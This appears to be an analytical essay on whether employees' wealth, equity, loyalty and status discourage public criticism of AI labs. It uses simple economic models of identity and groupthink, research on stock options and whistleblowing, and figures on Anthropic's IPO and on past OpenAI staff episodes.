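Most lab employees don't sign open letters. thezvi quotes estimates by Andrew Trask that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the July statement by the evening of its release, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. Even at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed and the company approved, about nine in ten employees had not signed. They may have disagreed, been busy or never seen it. A letter against an employer could draw few signatures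 for the same reasons, so a low number is weak evidence that anyone felt unable to sign.

The organizers have not published how many people they asked or how many refused. If the April organizers approached 1,000 Google employees to get 600 signatures, very little was holding people back, but if they approached 60,000, only 1% were willing to sign. Letters that attracted almost no support may also never have been published, which would make staff look bolder than they are.

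The four letters differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of loyalty. Their signers worked for different companies, and free speech at work, military contracts and automated research are not equally divisive. A fairer test would randomly show each employee at one lab one of two versions of the same request, addressed either to the government or to their own chief executive. If researchers measured beforehand how strongly employees identified with the lab, they could see whether the most attached were more likely to sign the version addressed to the government.

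## What does wealth do to loyalty, status and mission at AI labs?

A researcher with enough money can afford to lose her job, so wealth should make her less afraid to criticize her lab. But it could also give her new reasons to keep quiet, because most of her money probably came from the lab, much of it may still be in the lab's shares, and she may feel she owes the lab something for it. Nobody has measured either effect on lab staff, but a simple model shows what each would look like.

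### A simple model of the choice

In standard economic models, workers care only about income and effort. Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, added how workers see themselves. An insider in their model thinks she should act in the firm's interest, while an outsider thinks he should do as little as possible, and both feel worse when they depart from that ideal. A worker's utility, a number for how well off she feels, is then:

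Utility = ln(income) − effort + value of the identity − discomfort at departing from its ideal

The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra dollar matter less to someone who already has many. The firm can get hard work from an insider with a smaller bonus because she feels bad about slacking. Akerlof and Kranton's main example is West Point, the US military academy, which spends four years turning recruits into officers who would feel bad about themselves if they fell short.

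Their model is about effort, but we can adapt it to public dissent. The adaptation is only an illustration. Suppose a researcher criticizes her lab in public only if:

M > ln(W) − ln(W − L) + I

M is the moral value she places on speaking, W is her wealth, and L is what she would lose, so the difference between the two logarithms is her financial cost. I is the added deterrent from loyalty and status, such as guilt about hurting colleagues or fear of losing her place in the inner circle. Suppose two researchers would each lose $5 million by speaking, but one has $6 million and the other has $45 million.

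| | $6 million | $45 million |
|---|---|---|
| Financial cost of losing $5 million | 1.79 | 0.12 |
| Loyalty and status cost (I) | 1 | 1 |
| Total cost | 2.79 | 1.12 |
| If M = 0.9 | Silent | Silent |
| If M = 1.2 | Silent | Speaks |

When M is 0.9, the value of I alone is greater, so both researchers would stay silent even if speaking cost them nothing. When M is 1.2, only the richer researcher speaks. The extra $39 million changes the decision only for people whose M is between the two researchers' totals, 1.12 and 2.79. We don't know how many lab employees are in that range.

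The result also depends on the loss being a fixed sum. If each researcher lost half her wealth instead, the financial cost would be 0.69 for both, because halving any fortune lowers its logarithm by the same amount. Lab staff may well face proportional losses like this, since someone with more shares loses more when the price falls, and someone with a bigger grant usually has more unvested equity to forfeit. Wealth therefore protects a researcher best when she holds it outside her lab's shares.

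### How money could strengthen the other ties

The example gives both researchers the same I, but becoming rich at a lab could raise it, partly through gratitude. Umphress and colleagues found that identification was associated with unethical acts on behalf of an employer only among people who believed they should return good treatment, and few employers have treated staff as generously as a lab that made them rich. A rich researcher may also want to believe she earned her money honestly, which makes accusing the lab painful. If her friends there own shares too, criticism that lowers the share price would make them poorer.

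Suppose these feelings raise the richer researcher's I from 1 to 1.1. Her total cost becomes 1.22, so at M = 1.2 she now stays silent. A little gratitude cancels the effect of $39 million here because she was close to the borderline. Her I would have to rise to about 2.67 to make her as reluctant in general as the poorer researcher. Unless money strengthens the other ties a great deal, it should still free some people to speak.

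Akerlof and Kranton leave open whether identity replaces money or reinforces it. In their basic model it replaces money, because insiders, who identify with the firm, need smaller bonuses. But they suggest that if the model allowed more levels of effort, a firm might benefit from paying insiders larger bonuses, so that money and identity reinforce each other. Labs that recruit people for their mission and then pay them in shares may be combining the two in this way.

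Wealth can also lower M. A researcher who has persuaded herself that the missing tests didn't matter sees no moral value in telling anyone about them.

### When denial spreads

Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) explains how people who share a stake in a project can come to ignore the same bad news. Everyone in the model sees the same signal about the project's prospects, so nobody is copying a colleague who might know more. When the signal is bad, each person can accept it and stop putting in effort, or explain it away and carry on. Denial leads to poor decisions, but it lets people keep enjoying the prospect of success.

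Denial is more likely to spread among colleagues when it harms them. If a disappointing project is still worth pursuing, a researcher benefits from cheerful colleagues who carry on, which makes the bad news easier to accept and gives her less need to deny it. But if carrying on does damage, her colleagues' denial worsens her prospects. She would then have to accept both that the project is failing and that her colleagues are making it worse, so she has more reason to deny the truth herself. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

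In his model, the same group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial when:

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

Here q is the chance of good news, θH and θL are the project's value after good and bad news, and 1 − α is how much each person's payoff depends on what colleagues do. Suppose good news has a 70% chance, and the project is worth 1 after good news and −1 after bad. The left side is then 0.6 and the right side is 1 − α. Both outcomes are therefore possible if colleagues' actions count for more than 60% of each person's payoff and people care moderately about hope. People who care very little about hope accept bad news whatever others do, and people who care a great deal about it deny bad news.

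Company shares increase 1 − α, because a researcher whose fortune is in her lab's stock depends on the decisions of thousands of colleagues. Bénabou expects denial to be most common where people can't easily leave, and where a new and complex technology usually pays off but carries a small risk of disaster. He also shows that attitudes spread from leaders to subordinates, because leaders' mistakes affect subordinates more than subordinates' mistakes affect leaders. All of this could apply to an AI lab whose staff can't yet sell most of their shares.

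But the model applies only to some kinds of harm. If an early release would injure strangers while the lab's profits kept growing, colleagues who ignored the danger would not make the researcher poorer, and Bénabou's argument gives no reason to expect denial to spread. The model fits better if the release could ruin the lab or cause a catastrophe that hurt the staff along with everyone else, though selling her shares would not protect her from the catastrophe.

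Bénabou's examples suggest that being able to sell their employer's stock is not enough to make employees do so. Staff at the energy company Enron had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock. They could have moved the money at nearly any time before the company collapsed, but most never did. At the investment bank Bear Stearns, employees held 30% of the bank's stock until the last day. Some of these people may have been inattentive or optimistic. But someone who has explained away the warning signs sees no reason to sell, so the right to sell mainly helps those who already see the danger.

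There is more direct evidence that money can bias an individual's judgment. Bénabou cites an experiment in which people were assigned to be buyers or sellers and asked to predict future prices. Their predictions varied with what they stood to gain, even though the researchers paid them for accuracy. He acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of thinking across a whole firm.

Many lab staff openly say that AI could be catastrophic, so they are hardly in denial about the technology. If Bénabou's mechanism operates at labs, it probably affects what people believe about their own lab's precautions. His model also explains why a lab might want to protect critics before it has anything to hide, because once bad news arrives, everyone may prefer to silence the person who brought it, including people who would have supported the protection earlier.

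### Stock options and whistleblowing

The closest evidence on whether owning shares discourages employees from speaking up comes from research on accounting fraud. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees while misreporting their finances. Options gain value when the share price rises, and misreporting usually props up the price, so an employee with options would lose money by exposing it.

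The study covered 663 firms that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011, according to Fortune (2017). They issued 14% more options during the alleged misconduct than firms nobody had accused, and their rate of issuing options fell by 32% after the alleged misconduct stopped. Among the accused firms, those without a whistleblower had granted 78% more options than those with one.

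We would expect this if options bought silence, but other explanations are possible. A company that plans to expand may use options to hire staff and also be under pressure to exaggerate its profits. Staff at a firm with a fast-rising share price may also be happier and less suspicious. In a published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Sloan called the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects. The study compares companies, so it can't show that any particular employee knew about the fraud and kept quiet because of her options.

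Owning shares could also encourage people to report. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* explains that long-term shareholders benefit when someone stops a fraud before it grows, so executives with stock might be more willing to blow the whistle. But the paper also cites evidence for the opposite from Call and colleagues, and from Rose, Brink and Norman's work on unrestricted stock, which its owner is free to sell. A possible explanation is that an owner who can sell soon has a reason to keep quiet until she has sold. For example, a researcher whose shares become sellable in March may have her strongest financial reason to keep quiet just before then.

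It is less clear that shares make people identify with their employer. In the 1970s, the management scholar Richard Long studied a Canadian trucking company that its managers and staff had bought. Employees with shares were more attached to the company than those without, but they had chosen to buy, so they may have been more attached already. Katherine Klein later compared 37 companies with employee share plans and found that staff were more committed where the company put more stock into the plan.

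Commitment differs from identification, and most of these workers were building up retirement savings. Someone with $40 million in shares might feel far more bound to her company than they did, or less bound because she no longer needs a job.

### What Anthropic's staff own and what they can sell

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on November 19, 2026. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* that employees held an estimated $232 billion at that price, or about $44 million each across 5,300 people. This average is close to the wealth of the richer researcher in the example, but it is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, because early staff own much more than recent ones.

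The company's filing gives total holdings but not their distribution among staff. 凤凰网's *“史上最大IPO”，将造就数千名百万富翁* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, includes estimates from two private-market firms, Hill and Sacra. The press has since published other estimates, including Firoz's in *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires*.

| Estimate | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
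| 598 people with at least $100 million | Hill | Staff other than founders |
| At least 400 people with $100 million or more | CNBC, cited by Fore | Early hires |
| About 2,800 people with at least $1 million | Sacra | Vested equity of current and former staff, before tax, at a slightly lower valuation |
| About 5,100 millionaires | Firoz | Employees' wealth on paper |

The last two figures differ partly because Sacra counted only vested equity. An employee who joined six months ago could be a millionaire on paper with almost no vested equity. Reuters could not verify the estimates from Hill and Sacra, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic即将上市* (2026). If Hill is right, 598 people hold at least $60 billion, more than a quarter of the total held by staff.

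Length of service explains much of the gap. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its present staff joined after that. At the end of 2023, staff held options to buy shares for an average of 52 cents each. Someone hired in 2023 may have stock worth more than $100 million and could sell up to $25 million of it on the first day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO*.

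Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company announces its 2026 results. Someone with the average $44 million could get $4.4 million before tax on the first day and another $15.4 million before tax after the results, and would still hold more than half of her stock. Someone with $1 million could sell only $100,000 on the first day, which is not enough to retire on.

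The first sale alone would make dismissal bearable for many longer-serving staff, and some had a chance to sell shares even earlier. In February, *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026) reported that the company was offering to buy $5–6 billion of shares from current and former employees. If rich staff were staying quiet mainly because they feared poverty, some of them could have spoken before the listing.

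In the model, unvested shares can keep even a wealthy researcher silent. At the end of September, people with Anthropic options had $119 billion in paper gains on them, of which about $73 billion had vested. They had to keep working there to receive the other 39%. If a researcher's only wealth was in options and 39% of it was unvested, forfeiting that part would be a loss of 0.49 units, whether she had $6 million or $45 million, because the model counts the fraction of her wealth she loses. With I = 1, the total is 1.49, so she would stay silent at M = 1.2.

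The shares she keeps also rise and fall with the lab's reputation. If public criticism lowered the price by 1%, the average colleague would be $440,000 poorer on paper. There is no evidence that one employee's criticism would do that, and much larger swings are normal. The stock closed at $97.17 on its first day and had fallen to around $88 by the time *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* was published (Fore, 2026). Neither the critic nor her colleagues could tell how much of such a drop she had caused, but her colleagues might still blame her.

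The law may keep some employees from selling their shares when they most want to. US rules generally forbid insiders to trade on important information that the company has not made public. A researcher who knows of a hidden danger serious enough to move the share price might have to wait until the danger is public before selling. She could be wealthy on paper but unable to sell any shares before deciding whether to speak.

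### When the shares are for charity

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a commitment worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company also matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. Many early staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, so some probably already planned to donate before they became wealthy.

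A pledge to donate reduces a person's selfish interest in the share price but also gives them a moral reason to care about it. Suppose a researcher owns $40 million in shares and intends to give away $32 million. If the price falls by 10%, her charities lose $3.2 million, plus whatever the company would have added. If one of those charities can save a life for $5,000, she may see the fall as 640 deaths. She could then keep quiet about an early release and believe she was being unselfish.

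In the model, this kind of cost does not shrink as she grows richer. Her tenth million adds much less to her own life than her first did, but the two may be worth about the same to a large charity. So a very rich donor could care little about her own loss but still care a great deal about the value of her shares. If the founders' shares fell 10%, the causes they plan to support would lose $11.2 billion.

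This calculation of lost donations leaves out the people the release might harm. It also assumes that her criticism would lower the share price, although a single post or interview may have no visible effect. And it ignores whoever buys her shares. If the price is high only because investors don't know about the missing tests, the buyer, perhaps a pension fund, pays for her donation and loses money when the truth comes out.

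The argument is stronger when the criticism is wrong or misleading, because investors may then sell shares for less than they are worth and charities may lose money needlessly. But this doesn't justify hiding accurate information.

She could remove most of the conflict by selling the shares and donating the cash, or by donating the shares to a fund that sells them promptly, but many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. If she gives the shares to a charity that keeps them, the charity then has the conflict. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, transferred their stake to a nonprofit so they wouldn't profit personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). They no longer gain when the price rises, but the nonprofit does for as long as it holds the stake.

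None of this shows that planned donations have kept anyone quiet. Researchers could easily investigate this with a survey that presents the same flawed release to employees who plan to give their shares away and employees who don't, then compares how justified each group thinks it was.

### Hiring for the mission

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly said he worries that huge financial incentives make it harder to keep people who care about the mission. Fore's *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* cites an Axios report that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous workplace site that they had told the company they "would not be happy".

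The question tests whether someone would accept a costly decision by the company's leaders, but not whether she would object if they refused to make it. A person devoted to the mission and confident in its leaders could give the perfect answer and never criticize them.

The question is also a weak test of sincerity. Some candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on coaching for the hiring process, and anyone can prepare for the question once it has appeared in the news. Even an honest candidate is predicting how she would feel about losing shares she has never owned, and she may feel differently after watching their value rise for three years.

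If the interviews do select people who care little for money, wealth would do little to make those employees more willing to criticize their lab, because the financial risk never deterred them much. Their reasons for staying silent would have to be loyalty, fear that a less careful rival would win, or a belief that the lab is acting well.

### Getting rich and leaving

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) draws on interviews with three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company. They described a struggle to preserve its concern for safety as it grew from a small group of researchers to more than 5,000 people. A spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision and wanted AI companies to compete on safety.

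If they are right, growth has produced two groups of staff with different reasons not to criticize the lab in public. Early employees came mostly from the AI safety community. They have the most money, so they can best afford to speak out, but they have also worked at the lab longest and are probably closest to its founders. Many probably also hold senior posts, and promotion seems to make people identify more with a group. Newer employees may feel less attached to the lab, but they have more unvested equity to lose.

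The safety community could change this balance. Nolan reports that some of its prominent members now see Anthropic as a threat. More than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned in September, protested outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing. A researcher whose friends and reputation are in the safety community may once have gained status there by working at Anthropic. If the community now thinks badly of people who stay and say nothing, she also loses status by keeping silent. The term I in the model could then fall, or even become negative for someone who would gain more respect outside the lab than she lost inside.

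Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published on the day of the listing, raised the possibility that many staff would leave. It is too early to tell whether they will, because only weeks have passed and most of their shares are still locked up. But an exodus would not necessarily produce many critics, because wealth makes it easier to leave quietly as well as to speak out.

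In the model, a researcher who resigns forfeits her unvested shares whether or not she criticizes the lab, so losing them is no longer a reason to stay silent. If the lab can't take or restrict her vested shares either, she speaks only if M is greater than I. When I = 1, for example, she leaves and says nothing at M = 0.9, but leaves and explains why at M = 1.2. Her wealth no longer affects this choice, except through any effect her criticism has on the value of shares she still owns.

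Large fortunes have not produced many public critics, perhaps because they make it easier to leave quietly. A rich employee who disapproves of her lab can retire, start a company or work for a charity, and stay friends with her colleagues. Hirschman would have expected people who can easily leave to do so rather than protest. An employee who can't afford to quit may have more reason to stay and argue.

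### Two tests at OpenAI

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he had to choose between nearly $2 million in vested equity and his right to criticize the company. He refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and risked losing the equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its agreements.

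Kokotajlo said at the time that the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. In the model, losing 85% of a fortune counts as a loss of 1.90 units, slightly more than the poorer researcher's loss in the example. If he expected to lose all the equity, his M must have exceeded his I by at least 1.90 units. If he thought he had an even chance of keeping it, his expected loss was about half as large, but still about eight times the loss the model gives the researcher with $45 million for losing $5 million.

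Kokotajlo was far from the richest person at an AI lab, so great wealth was not necessary for speaking out. But his case doesn't show whether wealth would have helped others do so. The public knows about him because he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Some of those who signed may have done so because they had nothing critical to say.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter accusing the board of undermining the company's mission. They threatened to join Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. OpenAI reinstated him within five days.

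Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed this public criticism of the board, which legally controlled the company. They seem to have seen Altman and their colleagues, rather than the board, as the real OpenAI. By signing, they could defend the organization they identified with and say that they were also defending its mission.

They also had money at stake. Investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed if Altman stayed away and the staff left. Employees could have signed the letter out of loyalty to the company, to protect the sale of their shares, or because they feared being the only person on their team who hadn't signed.

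OpenAI had hired quickly that year, so some signers probably had few shares they could sell, which suggests that the share sale was not everyone's reason for signing. But more than nine in ten people signed, so we can't learn much by comparing signers with the few who refused. The letter would be better evidence if loyalty and money had favored different choices, for example if a board had offered staff a lucrative share sale on condition that they accept a leader they distrusted.

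### Comparisons that could separate the ties

Anthropic's sale rules give researchers a better opportunity to compare public criticism before and after employees can sell their shares, because employees will become able to sell in stages. The result researchers should expect depends on why employees were quiet.

| Main reason for silence | What should happen once staff can sell | Who should speak most |
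|---|---|---|
| Money | Criticism rises | People who have sold a lot and have little left unvested |
| Loyalty | Little changes while they still work there | People who identify weakly with the lab, often newer staff |
| Status | Little changes | People without high rank or access to leaders, or whose reputation lies outside the lab |
| Mission | Little changes unless the lab breaks a promise or its rivals improve | People who no longer think the lab serves the cause |

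A before-and-after comparison alone could mislead, because the lab might do something alarming in the same month, or a government might threaten it and make employees feel protective of it. Researchers could use staff at a lab that is still private as a comparison group, since industry news would affect both groups. They would also need to know when each person sold shares, because Anthropic had already offered to buy employees' shares in February.

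Public critics are so rare that even a large effect would be hard to detect. Suppose three of 5,000 employees criticize the lab in the six months before a sale date and six in the six months after. That is double, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time. Researchers could learn more from anonymous surveys, asking every employee before and after the sale date whether she had seen something she thought wrong, whether she had objected inside the lab, and whether she would say so in public.

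Rank, tenure and wealth tend to go together, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters, but there are exceptions. Hill's chief executive told Reuters that early employees who began in very junior jobs should do better financially than people who joined in senior posts just before the listing. An assistant hired in the first years may therefore be richer than a recently recruited director. The assistant should speak more freely than the director if wealth matters more than rank, and less freely if rank matters more. But she has also been there longer, so she may be more loyal.

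To separate the effect of wealth from that of tenure, researchers could compare people who joined at nearly the same time. Gülen reports that investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $380 billion in February 2026. If the company set share grants in dollars, an engineer hired shortly before the increase would have received about twice as many shares as one hired for the same job shortly after it. Both would have had almost the same time to grow attached to the lab, but one's shares would be worth about twice as much. If the richer engineers were more willing to criticize the lab once they had sold their shares, money would be the likely reason. If they were less willing, that would be the first good evidence that a fortune from a lab makes people more loyal to it.
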